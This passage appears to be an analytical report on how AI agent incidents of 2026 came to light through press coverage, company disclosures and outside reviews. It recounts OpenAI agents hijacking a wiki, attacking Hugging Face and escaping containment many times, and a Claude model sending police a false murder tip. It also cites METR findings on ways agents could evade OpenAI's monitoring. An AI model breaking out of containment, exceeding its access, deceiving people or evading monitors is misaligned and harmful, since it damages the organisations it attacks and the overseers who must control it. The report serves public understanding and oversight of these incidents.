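The clearest effect of the news stories was that OpenAI acknowledged an incident it had not mentioned before, one day after the first article about it. The stories and the published data also brought in the volunteers. By contrast, the road tests of Volkswagen's diesels drew little press attention at first.

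Press coverage probably explains the timing of OpenAI's reporting framework, which the company promised on 5 September and published eleven days later. But OpenAI had already written in its technical report of 26 August that it was reviewing how it responded to alignment incidents in training, so it might still have published a framework without the wiki story, perhaps later and with fewer cases.

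The OpenAI report that a European Commission spokesperson mentioned on 7 September was probably the one on Hugging Face, in which case the story about the hijacked German wiki did not cause OpenAI to file it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took the report to be about the wiki, and noted that the spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The sequence of events made it easy to conclude, without enough evidence, that the wiki story had forced OpenAI to file.

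OpenAI had sent its notices to more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) traces the review behind the notices to Hugging Face, not to the wiki. The review covered about 50 petabytes of records. OpenAI was using roughly 7,000 specialised AI chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A company could hardly have planned and carried out a review of that size in three weeks because of one article.

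The reporting may still have affected how wide the review became and how soon people heard from OpenAI. Reuters's sources had described resistance to a wider investigation, and five days later the company referred to a "broader review". One of its agents had bypassed restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, but the Australian authorities did not learn of it until September. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that timing was due to pressure from the press or to a slow search that had only just reached the relevant records.

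OpenAI sent some of the notices because it could not tell whether the information its agents had reached was meant to be public, so the figure of 100 is not a count of break-ins.

The wiki story contributed less to the official inquiries. California's formal investigation concerned Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit of 16 November was also mainly about that attack, and the complaint is rather dismissive of press coverage, saying it evoked "science fiction fantasies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports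 that the FTC opened the inquiry in the summer. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) notes that the New York Post, which broke the news, said the inquiry had been going on for months. The inquiry almost certainly began before anyone had written about DseWiki.

The stories may have given California more to ask about, since the state's complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". According to the state, OpenAI instead provided material that included blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is accurate, a subpoena had so far produced little that was not already public.

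### Who made each incident public

Outsiders exposed DseWiki, but the labs announced several other incidents of 2026 themselves. In the Hugging Face case, both an outside company and a lab made disclosures. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI said the following week that its own models were responsible. OpenAI then disclosed that the same agents had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

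Anthropic announced four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. On 9 October it reported further unintended actions on real websites. In one, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

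| Incident | Who made it public first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems, May | Outside researchers, September | OpenAI said it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki, May to July | Outside researchers, with Reuters, 4 September | OpenAI confirmed it the next day |
| Similar messages on other sites, May to July | Outside researchers, from 4 September | Much of it remained unconfirmed |
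| OpenAI agent at Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June | Uncertain | OpenAI told the authorities in September |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | The victim | OpenAI said its models were responsible |
| Four more services in the same attack | OpenAI, July | OpenAI called them less serious |
| Agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, July | OpenAI, at a security conference | METR's review left it out |
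| Four break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic, July to September | Anthropic published its own assessment |
| A separate Claude case | UK government testers | Anthropic's assessment did not include it |
| Claude's actions on real websites, including the police tip | Anthropic, October | Anthropic suspended live internet access in internal evaluations |
| Meta model in another company's systems | Uncertain; news reports in August | Meta confirmed it |
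| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | Uncertain; news reports in September | Google confirmed it |

Companies disclosed the incident first in four of the twelve rows, and outside researchers did in three. Reporters working alone were not clearly first in any row. Researchers found the wiki, but Reuters provided sources they could not, people who knew what OpenAI had done about it.

Company disclosures sometimes contained facts that no outsider could have found. OpenAI's August report said that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June and that on-call staff had decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This disclosure was embarrassing for OpenAI and would have been newsworthy as a leak. But companies' first accounts can be incomplete. In September, Kobie's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents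 did more than first thought* reported that both companies had to add to their earlier accounts.

The table cannot show how many incidents stayed hidden. Katz (2026) reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that California alleges OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. Dividing the number of public cases by 80 would not give the share of incidents that were exposed, because one escape can affect many organisations and another may never leave the company's network. Several of the table's rows could also be split or merged, which would change the totals.

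The order of announcements also doesn't show why a company came forward. OpenAI would have struggled to hide its part in an attack that Hugging Face had already disclosed and could investigate. Anthropic may have come forward on principle, or because the affected companies would have noticed. Labs missing from the table, such as xAI, may have had no incidents, or may have looked for them less thoroughly.

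Even lists that others compile need checking. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) groups the OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic cases in an AI-written summary. Readers could take its wording to mean that all three companies' models had attacked Hugging Face.

### Reviewers who see more, on the company's terms

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out the six-day outside review of the Hugging Face attack. METR (2026) could quote the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes as it reasons. Von Arx's group had only what the agents posted in public, and it acknowledged gaps in its understanding of what they had done. The attack involved about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. No source could have explained all that to a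 reporter, and leaking that much material would have been very dangerous for the source.

But the review dealt mostly with the week from 7 to 13 July. It left out earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI had investigated the attack, as Redwood Research also stated. Given those dates, the reviewers had no reason to look at DseWiki, which the agents had left by 2 July. The review's scope also excluded whether managers had resisted a wider investigation, which four people discussed with Reuters.

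Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that groups like METR depend on the labs for access and have to weigh how hard they can push without losing it. In October, OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been METR's technical contact.

METR's work that same month is evidence against the strongest version of Krueger's concern. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several ways an agent could escape OpenAI's monitoring, and said that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) when the testing began. METR also called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A group that only wanted to stay in favour would have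 written something milder. METR was also open about the limits of its Hugging Face review and took no payment for it. Its dependence may affect which questions it gets to examine more than what it says about them.

Reporters have more independence than invited investigators but less access. OpenAI could not restrict which dates Reuters covered, but Reuters could not read the agents' reasoning or demand a log. Its sources also risked their jobs, while METR's staff had permission to be there. Reporters can also depend on access granted by a company, as Fortune did when it put Elizabeth Holmes on its cover.

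Reporting and outside review are most useful together. A reporter can ask why a review covered only one week, and a reviewer can check whether a leaked incident was typical. Regulators may draw on both. The FTC plans to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). That could reveal facts METR has not published, but labs may become more reluctant to admit reviewers whose notes could reach an investigator.

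The public still cannot check much of what reviewers see. When METR examined Anthropic's risk report, it saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers learned METR's opinion but could not see the examples, whereas anyone who doubted the DseWiki researchers could download the messages and read them.
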